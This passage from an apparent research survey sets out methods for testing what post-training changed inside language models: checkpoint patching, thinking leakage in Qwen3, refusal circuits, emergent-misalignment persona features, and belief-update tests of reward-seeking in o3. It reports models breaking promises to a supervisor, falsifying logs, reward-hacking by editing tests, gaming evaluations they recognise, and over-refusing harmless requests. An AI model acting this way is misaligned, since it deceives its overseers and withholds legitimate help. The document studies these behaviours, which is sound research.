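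Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they estimate, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart. They argue that a method's success on a task supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. Some interpretability researchers would object that working on well-chosen practical tasks is proof enough. Joshi and colleagues' argument is convincing for internalization, because claiming that a model internalized a behavior means claiming something about its behavior beyond the tests already run.

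For a hypothetical patching study of system-prompt priority, a claim that meets these requirements might read:

> Copying the outputs of heads A, B and C from a system-role version of a prompt into a user-role version restores 0.70 of the gap in logit difference on average. We tested conflicts between two English formatting instructions, in a fixed order, on prompts we did not use to choose the heads. The evidence does not show whether these heads respond to the developer's authority or only to the marker tokens of the system message, and other heads may be able to produce the same effect.

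## How to find what training changed by comparing the model before and after

Experiments on the trained model alone can show that a component causes a behavior, but the component may have caused it before post-training. Attributing the behavior to post-training therefore requires testing the earlier checkpoint too.

Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and adding this direction to the residual stream makes the model refuse. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned only to predict text, and added it to a fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model then refused 85% of inputs, a higher rate than the base model reached with the same direction. Someone who studied only the fine-tuned model could have found a direction that causes refusal and assumed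 that fine-tuning had created it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on copying tasks, where refusal relied mainly on the components that had mattered most before refusal training.

A component that becomes active during training may not cause the improvement. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that take part in solving problems after post-training but not before. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, removing such heads raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing heads that only the base model had used raised it by the same amount. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, removing the new heads lowered accuracy from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem.

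### The steps of a comparison

1. Have the trained model and the checkpoint from just before its training read identical text.
2. Locate the differences, by layer, token position and direction.
3. Move the changed part from the trained model into the original one, to see whether the improvement comes with it. Then move the original part into the trained model, to see whether the improvement disappears.
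4. Repeat the exchange with random parts of the same size, and with a matched control, such as a model trained on similar data without the behavior of interest.

In the third step, researchers should move the difference they found into the base model, because the feature they expected to matter may not account for the improvement. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) moved one geometric feature of the activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model, and accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Moving a small set of directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%.

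Mixing two models can also produce effects that neither model has. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations between base and fine-tuned checkpoints in both directions. In one case, the base model with the fine-tuned model's activations scored −0.48 on the paper's measure, although the fine-tuned model scored only −0.04. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controlled for this by comparing each exchange with one in which both checkpoints read the same problem, so that any disruption from crossing checkpoints cancels out. With this control, it found no sign on 15 pairs of addition problems that later training had changed how the model represents a carried digit, but so few pairs could have missed a small change.

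A further complication is that a change in the late layers may work only together with changes in the early ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests for this by combining the early layers of either model with the late layers of either model. Let *Y*(early, late) be the logit difference between the token that the trained model prefers and the token that the base model prefers. The effect of swapping in the trained late layers is then

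Δ(base) = *Y*(base, trained) − *Y*(base, base)

Δ(trained) = *Y*(trained, trained) − *Y*(trained, base)

and the difference between the two shows how much the late change depends on the early one.

| Trained model | Effect after base early layers | Effect after trained early layers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Five instruction-tuned models, average | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

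OpenMath2's late layers work about equally well with early layers from before or after training. In the instruction-tuned models, most of the late layers' effect disappears without the trained early layers, so a study that examined only the trained model could wrongly describe the late layers as a self-contained mechanism.

Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses in four formats. One model in each pair received requests for a format in ordinary language, and the other received made-up codes. Both followed at least 99.8% of the requests on new problems, but the late layers depended more on the early ones in the model trained on codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Models with equal scores can therefore compute their responses differently. A change that involves more of the network is also not necessarily better internalized, since the more interdependent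 change here was a memorized list of arbitrary codes.

### Thinking leakage: a gain from a mode the model already had

The most thorough comparison of this kind is in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers the Qwen3 models. These models have two modes that use the same weights. In thinking mode, the model writes long reasoning between an opening and a closing marker and then answers. In non-thinking mode, the chat template inserts the two markers with nothing between them, and the model answers straight away.

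Zhu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers to mathematics problems. On 90 AIME problems, with two attempts at each, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. But the original model already scored 0.74 in thinking mode. The training might have taught the model new ways to solve problems, or it might have led the model to use its existing thinking-mode reasoning in non-thinking mode, which would be a case of the reactivation explanation.

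The first evidence was that the trained model had come to resemble the original model's thinking mode.

| Qwen3-8B | Original, non-thinking | Trained, non-thinking | Original, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Words such as "wait" per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | about 120–130 |
| Win rate | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| Activation shift | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |

The figures for length and reflective words in thinking mode cover all three model sizes. The win rate compares scores that measure how much more probable a response is under the original model after a thinking-mode prompt than after a non-thinking one. In 94% of comparisons, a response from the trained model scored higher than a non-thinking response from the original model.

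The activation shift compares two differences, both measured at the middle layer on the same text. The vector **v** is the difference between the original model's average activations in its two modes, and **δ** is the change that training made in non-thinking mode:

α = (**δ** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖²

A value of 0.56 means that training moved the activations 56% of the way toward thinking mode along **v**. Training also moved them 0.58 times the length of **v** in directions unrelated to **v**, so the shift toward thinking mode is only part of what changed.

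Zhu and colleagues did not accept these measures as evidence of where the accuracy came from, because a new skill could also produce longer answers with more checking, as thinking mode does. They therefore intervened on the weights, the activations and the attention heads.

**Scaling the weight update.** Without further training, researchers can run a model with weights **W**₀ + *c***ΔW**, where **W**₀ is the original weights and **ΔW** is the change that training made. Values of *c* above 1 exaggerate whatever the training did.

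| *c* | Accuracy | Responses with the closing marker | Responses finished within 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 6% | 97% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 19% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 51% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 54% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 41% | 34% |

Accuracy peaked at 0.72, below the 0.74 of thinking mode. This ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly a fifth of the responses at *c* = 3 reached the length limit, and a larger limit might have raised accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also tried the different values of *c* on the same 90 problems.

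The closing marker is more revealing because nothing in non-thinking mode requires it, the reward did not depend on it, and the original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking responses. The scaled models wrote it at a median position 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in thinking mode. An unrelated new skill seems unlikely to make a model close a block of reasoning it had never opened, and at the usual place.

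**Exchanging part of the activations.** Scaling creates new models, so Zhu and colleagues also tested the trained 8B model itself. They used only the original model and 128 training prompts to find eight directions at each layer that separate the original model's two modes. One token with huge activations accounted for 99.8% of the variation until they dropped the first few tokens and rescaled the rest.

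While one model wrote a response, the researchers ran the other model on the same tokens and patched its activations into the first model along only these eight directions. In a new sample, the original model scored 0.189 and the trained model scored 0.411, a gain of 0.222.

| Directions exchanged | Gain removed from the trained model | Gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
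| Eight with the most variation in ordinary activations | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random | −3% | 10% |

Each condition had 180 responses, and training added 40 correct ones. Restoring the original values in the eight directions removed 30 of these, compared with 9 for the directions with the most ordinary variation. Zhu and colleagues chose this comparison, the number of directions and the layers before they saw any AIME results, so it is the strongest evidence in the study. The reverse exchange added 20 correct answers, compared with 10 for the same control, and a gap of 10 could easily be due to chance.

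The 75% has another possible explanation. Restoring the eight directions also shortened the average response from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens. If training had taught a new skill that needs a long response, the shortening would have removed the benefit of that skill too. The reverse exchange doesn't fully rule this out, because the trained model processes the same text and may pass on the results of its own new computation.

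In a simpler experiment in the study's appendix, Zhu and colleagues used only the original model. They took the difference between its average activations in thinking and non-thinking modes and added it at one layer while the model ran in non-thinking mode. Accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.60, a larger gain than training produced. When they added the difference at half strength, the model used about as many reflective words as the trained model but scored only 0.29, so more reflection alone doesn't explain the gain from training.

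The two modes differ only in the empty block at the end of the prompt, so Zhu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry its influence to the response. About 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention. They used attention knockout to stop the response from attending to the block in the 5% of heads that attended to it most. In Qwen3-8B, this moved the original model's activations 78% of the way to thinking mode, while doing the same to random heads moved them 3%.

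They then copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original. A single head in layer 18 reproduced 44% of the activation shift, and it reproduced the same share on 60 responses that were not used to select it. This head gave the block 25% of its attention. The three heads with the largest effects were all in the top 5% for attention to the block, but they did not include the head that attended to it most, at 64%.

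These experiments on the heads measured activations and word probabilities on fixed text. Zhu and colleagues did not test how many answers the trained model gets right with the heads disabled, so the heads' share of the accuracy gain is unknown.

A difference may also appear far from the weights that cause it. More than 99% of the shift toward thinking mode came from the original weights responding to changed inputs. Deleting the part of the update that writes directly into the eight directions gave an accuracy of 0.435, compared with 0.431 for the full update. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws the same distinction. Swapping activations between models shows where information takes effect, but finding its source requires swapping weights.

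The experiments are good evidence that most of the gain in Qwen3-8B came from reasoning the model could already do. However, they cover only 90 problems in one subject and one family of models, and the exchange of directions was tested only on the 8B model. A quarter of the gain remained after that exchange, so the model may also have learned something new. Qwen3 is also a special case because it has a second, better mode to draw on.

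The design would suit a study of how training makes a model prioritize its system prompt. Researchers could find the directions that separate the original model's activations with and without a reminder to obey the system prompt, then swap the values along those directions between the original and trained models. If restoring the original values in the trained model removed most of its gain in compliance, training probably worked in much the same way as the reminder.

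### Visual reasoning: more attention to the image, and a test of the layers

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studies models that read both images and text, built with three published training recipes. Each recipe has a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. The paper starts from the observation that, after reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning tokens attended more to the image tokens in the middle and late layers under all three recipes.

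Li and colleagues then tested the layers in which the shift occurred. They divided each model into early, middle and late thirds and built hybrids from the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning. They scored the hybrids on reasoning, using text mathematics problems, and on what they call vision-to-reasoning alignment. A question counts toward alignment only if the model answers it correctly both from the image and from a written description of it.

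| Recipe and score | Before | With trained middle and late layers | Fully trained | Fully trained, late layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner, alignment | 55 | 59 | 61 | 63 |
| OpenMMReasoner, reasoning | 78 | 81 | 78 | 78 |
| MMR1, alignment | 46 | 51 | 54 | 50 |
| MMR1, reasoning | 60 | 61 | 62 | 64 |
| Revisual, alignment | 56 | 59 | 59 | 58 |
| Revisual, reasoning | 81 | 85 | 88 | 84 |

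Transplanting the trained middle and late layers raised every score in the table by 1 to 5 points, and Li and colleagues conclude that these layers carry transferable improvements. The last column is evidence against this for the late layers. When a trained model got its old late layers back, no score fell by more than 4 points, and two rose. It is harder to explain why giving the MMR1 model only the trained early layers raised its reasoning score from 60 to 79, when the fully trained model scored 62. Either the scores are very noisy or the hybrid has an effect of its own, and both possibilities weaken conclusions drawn from differences of a few points.

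In the second experiment, they repeated the reinforcement learning for one recipe with a third of the layers frozen.

| | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| After, nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| After, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| After, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| After, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

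When Li and colleagues froze the late layers, reasoning still rose by the full 8 points and alignment by 6 of 8, which contradicts their claim that freezing those layers eliminates the improvements. At most, the late layers account for a small part of the gain in alignment. Freezing tests whether the gain requires changes in those layers, but the normally trained model could still use them, because training may find a solution in another part of a network when it cannot change one part.

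The study never tests the attention shift itself, because transplanting or freezing a layer acts on its attention heads and feed-forward part together. A direct test, as with HIPO, would lower the trained model's attention to the image to its level before training and measure the scores again. A simpler first check would be to measure attention in the model trained with frozen late layers. If attention to the image in those layers was no higher than before training, the gain in reasoning could not depend on a shift there.

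### Three ways of training refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether different training methods produce refusal in different ways inside a model. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each with three methods:

- ordinary supervised fine-tuning on safe responses
- supervised fine-tuning on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe
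- ORPO, a form of preference training

In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama, after ordinary fine-tuning, the largest effect came from an attention head that works against refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from a feed-forward part that promotes refusal, and after ORPO the effects were spread over many feed-forward parts. In Qwen3, feed-forward parts dominated whichever method the researchers used, so the components involved depended on the model as well as the method.

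Nguyen and colleagues treat refusal as shallow when it depends on a few fragile components, and argue that the internal structure predicts which attacks will succeed. However, their results for Gemma suggest that structure alone predicts attack success poorly.

| Gemma-2-9B | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Refusal inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.1% | 0.4% | (not compared here) |
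| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0% | 36.0% | Spread evenly over components |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% | Uneven, mainly feed-forward parts |
| ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | Spread evenly over components |

Ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO have the same description in the last column but very different rates of successful attack. Both also made the model refuse about a third of a set of harmless requests chosen to look harmful, which suggests that the model relies on a surface cue, such as alarming words. The even spread of refusal over components doesn't reveal this, because a shortcut can involve many components.

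The comparison between methods is not fully controlled. ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods 20,000, and the responses with reasoning contain text that the others lack. The ranking of components was also unstable for Gemma under ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO. When the researchers resampled their prompts, the rank correlations were only 0.45 and 0.39, compared with 0.93 for training with reasoning. Between two runs of the same ORPO model under matched conditions, the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

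Nguyen and colleagues patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts within each checkpoint, but not between a trained model and its base model. Their study therefore shows that refusal depends on different components after different training. It does not show how much of each arrangement the base model already had.

### Persona features and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o before and after such training to find out why this happens.

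The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a large set, here 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They ran both models on 44 prompts, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. They kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text when a morally dubious character is speaking.

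Steering the original model toward this feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues also trained models on *correct* advice in the same subjects as a matched control. The change in the feature's activity perfectly separated these models from the misaligned ones, so training on car maintenance or health is not enough to raise that activity. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) builds this kind of control into the search, so that changes due only to the subject cancel out.

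The steering results would be weaker evidence on their own, because the researchers selected the features for their steering effects. In another experiment, steering the original model toward the toxic persona, without any training, made it better at predicting every one of the incorrect datasets and worse at predicting almost all of the correct ones. This explains why training on bad advice would strengthen the toxic persona feature. The persona makes bad advice easier to predict, and strengthening it also brings out the persona's other behaviors.

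This suggests that a broad change in behavior can have a fairly shallow cause, namely a stronger version of something the model learned in pretraining. The change was also easy to reverse. When a model trained on insecure code was fine-tuned on 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment fell to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The narrow habit of writing insecure code was more persistent than the general misbehavior. After this retraining, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

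The feature's activity also rose before the behavior changed, with a clear increase when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. Such a feature could serve as an early warning. The finding also matters for internalization claims, because a real internal change, even in a feature known to control the behavior, may be too small to affect what the model does.

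Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, a grader could detect it reliably, and the training was short and narrow. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the 44 prompts that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th. Inspecting the top hundred features would have found it, but a full post-training run changes far more, and a subtle shortcut might rank much lower.

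## How to test which reason the behavior follows

Researchers can also test what a behavior depends on without looking inside the model. They change one candidate reason, hold the others fixed, and see whether the behavior changes.

### Setting the reason against the cue

The simplest test uses pairs of prompts in which the intended reason and a surface cue favor different answers. Suppose a trained model receives conflicting instructions in the system and user messages, and it follows the system instruction 95% of the time when that instruction comes first. The researchers then put the user message first without changing any words, and the model follows the system instruction only 30% of the time.

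| Share of conflicts won | Instruction comes first | Instruction comes second |
|---|---|---|
| **System role** | 95% | 30% |
| **User role** | 70% | 5% |

Two measurements, one for each order, fill all four cells because the user instruction wins whenever the system instruction loses. Moving an instruction from the user role to the system role without changing its position raises its win rate by 25 points. Moving it from second place to first without changing its role raises the rate by 65 points. This hypothetical model responds to both role and position, but mostly to position. In a model that followed only role, the system instruction would win 95% of the time in both orders, while in one that followed only position, it would win 95% of the time when it came first and 5% when it came second. All three models look the same on ordinary prompts, where the system message comes first.

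The test has to change only the cue. Wang and colleagues made their model easier to attack by placing general sentences before the key instruction. These sentences added content as well as moving the key instruction further from the start, so the researchers also placed them after the instruction, where they did much less harm.

A paired test covers only the cues that someone thought to vary. Wang and colleagues trained their model on swapped examples, which raised its success against one type of attack from 33% to 96%, but the model still relied on position.

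### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Researchers can easily swap the order of two messages in a prompt, but some candidate reasons are beliefs the model already has before it reads the prompt. One is its belief about what the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in reinforcement learning, rewards. Researchers have to change this belief to distinguish a model that pursues high scores from one that does what its developer intends.

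Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, do this with synthetic document fine-tuning. They generate thousands of articles, memos and forum threads set in a world where some chosen statement is true, and train the model on them. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, train two copies of the same model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature *f* and another authority prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

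grader gap = *R*(grader prefers *f*, other prefers not-*f*) − *R*(grader prefers not-*f*, other prefers *f*)

where *R* is the share of a copy's outputs that have the feature. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Most of the experiments use features of Python code that don't affect whether it is correct. For example, a program can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a longer loop. The other authorities are the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. The law serves as a control because a model has little reason to take it into account while coding.

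Instilling one belief would not be enough to show which reason the behavior follows. If a model is taught that the grader prefers comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The invented figures below are for two models that would write comprehensions half the time without any instilled belief.

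| Preferences in the documents | Model that serves the grader | Model that serves users |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: comprehensions. Users: not mentioned | 80% | 80%, if it assumes users agree |
| Grader: comprehensions. Users: loops | 80% | 20% |
| Grader: loops. Users: comprehensions | 20% | 80% |
| **Grader gap** | 80 − 20 = **+60** | 20 − 80 = **−60** |

Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early experiments. They built a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents about the EU law alone. The model reasoned that leadership must want compliance with the law, and wrote comprehensions to please leadership. Its behavior changed about as much whichever authority the documents described, so the experiment could not identify which authority it served. The contrast also guards against the simpler possibility that the documents merely bring comprehensions to mind,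 because both copies should then write more of them and the increase largely cancels out in the gap.

The documents describe only what each authority prefers. They never describe how AI models behave, because a model could imitate those descriptions. Each authority has about 4,600 documents, and the sets are matched in total length.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run that built up the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding features, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Each copy produced about 300 outputs per set.

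Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against all three other authorities. The estimated probability of growth rounds to 1.000 in each case. For pairs without the grader, that probability ranges from 0.62 to 0.98, and the changes were much smaller. The gap in the grader's favor clearly grew on short Python problems, but on coding tasks built around moral dilemmas, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

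These probabilities account only for the limited number of outputs. Each result comes from one fine-tuned copy per condition, and all the checkpoints come from one training run. The researchers repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and the final rates all fell between 82% and 86%. But any two repeats shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more.

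The results on honesty matter more for alignment. In the Broken Promises test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but it can get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. This time the documents set task completion against honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
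|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 runs, so the 95% margin is roughly 7 points for the early gap and 5 for the late one, and sampling error cannot explain the difference between them. Højmark and colleagues mostly report gaps in log-odds, ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)), because percentage-point gaps are compressed when rates are near 0 or 100%. In log-odds, the two gaps are about 0.7 and 4.2. The gap on the coding tasks also grows in plain percentages, so the growth doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

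The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion did not make it dishonest. It went on breaking promises at nearly the same rate when only leadership favored honesty, but almost stopped when only the grader did. In one run where only leadership favored honesty, the model recalled leadership's position, reasoned that failed tests would lose it the grader's approval, then made the promise and broke it.

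In a second test, Log Falsification, the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. Both tests resemble the scenarios in the documents, so they provide little evidence about honesty in very different situations.

The most serious alternative explanation for the growing gap is memory. Later checkpoints mention the documents' contents more often while they work, and what they mention is almost always the grader's preference. A model that rarely recalls the users' preference while working cannot act on it, even if it would otherwise do so. When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled both preferences well. The gap also grew among outputs whose reasoning correctly recalled at least one authority's preference, with a probability of at least 0.997 for every pair that included the grader. But in the ten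 task sets added for this part of the study, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs, so the comparison is between a small, unusual group and a larger one. Højmark and colleagues suggest a better control, not yet run, that sets the grader against Python's official style guide. The style guide is at least as closely tied to code as a grader is, so the model should recall it as readily.

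### Checking the method on models with known preferences

Nobody knows in advance which authority o3 serves, so the researchers also built three models for which they knew the answer. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, with at least 280 outputs per condition, every model's gaps favored the authority it was trained to please. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

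On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and training shifted that preference toward users on all four sets, but not always enough to reverse it. This suggests that the method is better at showing whether training made a model more or less reward-seeking than at showing which authority the model puts first. The o3 result compares checkpoints, so this weakness affects it less.

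A more independent check used two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained to reward-hack. Both had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from reward-seeking, because a model could learn one trick for passing tests without considering what a grader would reward. Still, training that rewards cheating should usually increase the gap.

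| Average grader gap on comprehensions | Unmodified | Trained to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Each rate behind these averages rests on about 1,000 outputs. Redwood separately had the impression that the gpt-oss model learned to reward hack faster and reasoned about rewards more openly, which fits its larger increase. These results are the best evidence that the gap reflects something real, because Højmark and colleagues trained neither model and their documents never mention the exploits the models had learned. The comparison between the two models is less exact, partly because the documents concern OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to Kimi, a model from another company.

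### Side effects, and gaps near zero

Training on 9,000 documents can change more than one belief. On Broken Promises, both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the original, probably because so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both.

The procedure can also weaken the disposition it is meant to measure. The three purpose-built models chose their favored authority's option in 67 to 72% of test scenarios before the belief training and in 37 to 46% afterward, though they still chose it far more often than any other authority's. After the belief training, the gpt-oss reward hacker edited the test files in 2% of runs, no more than the unmodified model did, but it still passed a deliberately impossible test more often (39% against 16%) by writing code that treated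 that test as a special case. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models before and after on a broad set of unrelated prompts, which would be the obvious way to look for other changes.

A gap near zero is harder to interpret than a large one. It could mean that what the grader rewards doesn't influence the model, that the model never acquired the belief, or that it has the belief but doesn't think of it during the task. Kimi K2.5 showed the last problem on Broken Promises, where its gaps were small or negative. It mentioned the preferences about error handling in only about 1% of the relevant outputs, and it almost never used the style in question, whatever the documents had taught it. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, so a first attempt on a new model could easily fail to produce a gap.

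Before treating a small gap as evidence against reward-seeking, researchers should ask the trained copies what each authority prefers and check how often that knowledge appears in their reasoning on the task. As a positive control, they should take a version of the model built to please the grader and train it on the same documents.

The method could be adapted to test why a model prioritizes the system prompt. One copy of the model would learn that the grader rewards following the latest instruction, while the developer wants the system prompt to take priority. The other copy would learn the reverse. If the second copy followed the system prompt more often than the first, the original training would have taught the model to do what earns reward, and the model would put the system prompt first only because it currently guesses that this earns reward.

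### When the model suspects a test

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work. Højmark and colleagues also tried this and found that it could detect reward-seeking but not measure it consistently. When they stated the preferences in the user message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader by 40 points over users and by 19 over OpenAI's leadership. After they added one line of metadata that labeled the task a "subtle bug", the gaps were −5 and −9. In some transcripts, the model treats the stated conflict as a trap, so it chooses against the grader.

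On the o3 checkpoints, the prompt method also failed to reproduce the growth seen with belief training. The gaps were larger at the early checkpoint when the preferences were in the system or developer message. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the prompt method, partly because they expect reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking. That reason is close to circular, since the increase is what they set out to test. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever drove its behavior. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better reason to distrust the prompt method, because one irrelevant line should not change which authority a model follows.

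Almost any good result in an alignment test could be explained by the model recognizing that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research examined this in their 2025 study of anti-scheming training, which was meant to stop models from covertly pursuing their own goals. The released o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the study found this awareness causally influenced how often the model misbehaved. Højmark and colleagues cite another result from the same study, that the anti-scheming training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They call this support preliminary.

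Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced o3's remarks about being in an alignment test back to its capabilities training. The share of alignment tests in which the model made such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during that training, although it included no alignment tasks. In capabilities tests, the share stayed at zero.

Another experiment compared two versions of a quiz with opposite incentives. In the first, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. In the second, scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated, but it mentioned evaluation more as training went on only in the version that gave it a reason to underperform. How often a model mentions a test therefore depends on its incentives as well as on whether it has noticed the test.

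Newer studies disagree about how much recognizing a test matters. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness of being tested sometimes made misaligned actions more likely. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. These findings are compatible if what a model says about being tested doesn't reliably show what it has recognized. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) treats recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it as three separate things.

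*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined whether six open models recognize tests and whether they say so. A linear probe separated test prompts from real users' conversations with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores hardly predicted which replies did (the strongest correlation was below 0.19). The models may often recognize tests without saying so, or the probe may be responding to something else, such as topic or style, which also differ between benchmark questions and ordinary conversations.

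Deleting the transcripts that mention a test is a weak safeguard. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) used this method to check a difference between two ways of giving a model a hint. It removed 2.7% of the transcripts in one condition and 0.9% in the other, and the original difference barely changed. That is useful evidence that stated awareness of being tested did not produce the result, but it cannot rule out unstated awareness.

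A stronger test keeps the situation the same and varies only the signs that it is a test, such as placeholder names or an implausibly tidy set of files. This test also has limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, which better design can reduce, from awareness that comes from the task. A model asked to make a high-stakes decision that nobody currently gives to AI has good reason to suspect a test, even if the files look realistic. Researchers reading the model's reasoning should also distinguish suspicion of a test from concern about a grader. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) instructs scorers to record separately whether the reasoning mentions a grader, gives the grader as a reason to act, or expresses suspicion of a test.

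The problem is growing. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Contrastive belief training avoids one source of suspicion, because the test prompt contains no statement about graders. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 outputs for signs that a model doubted the planted beliefs and found one, from a reward hacker. The search could only detect doubts the models expressed. A more capable model might also notice that its beliefs had been altered.

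The released o3 would be a good model to test with this method. On Log Falsification, its misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the end of capabilities training to 0.7% at release, and its reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or learned not to mention its other reasons. Højmark and colleagues tested only checkpoints from before the safety training. If the released model falsified logs again when it believed that the grader rewards falsification but leadership wants honesty, that would be strong evidence that its honesty depends on the grader.

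## How to test the behavior far from its training data

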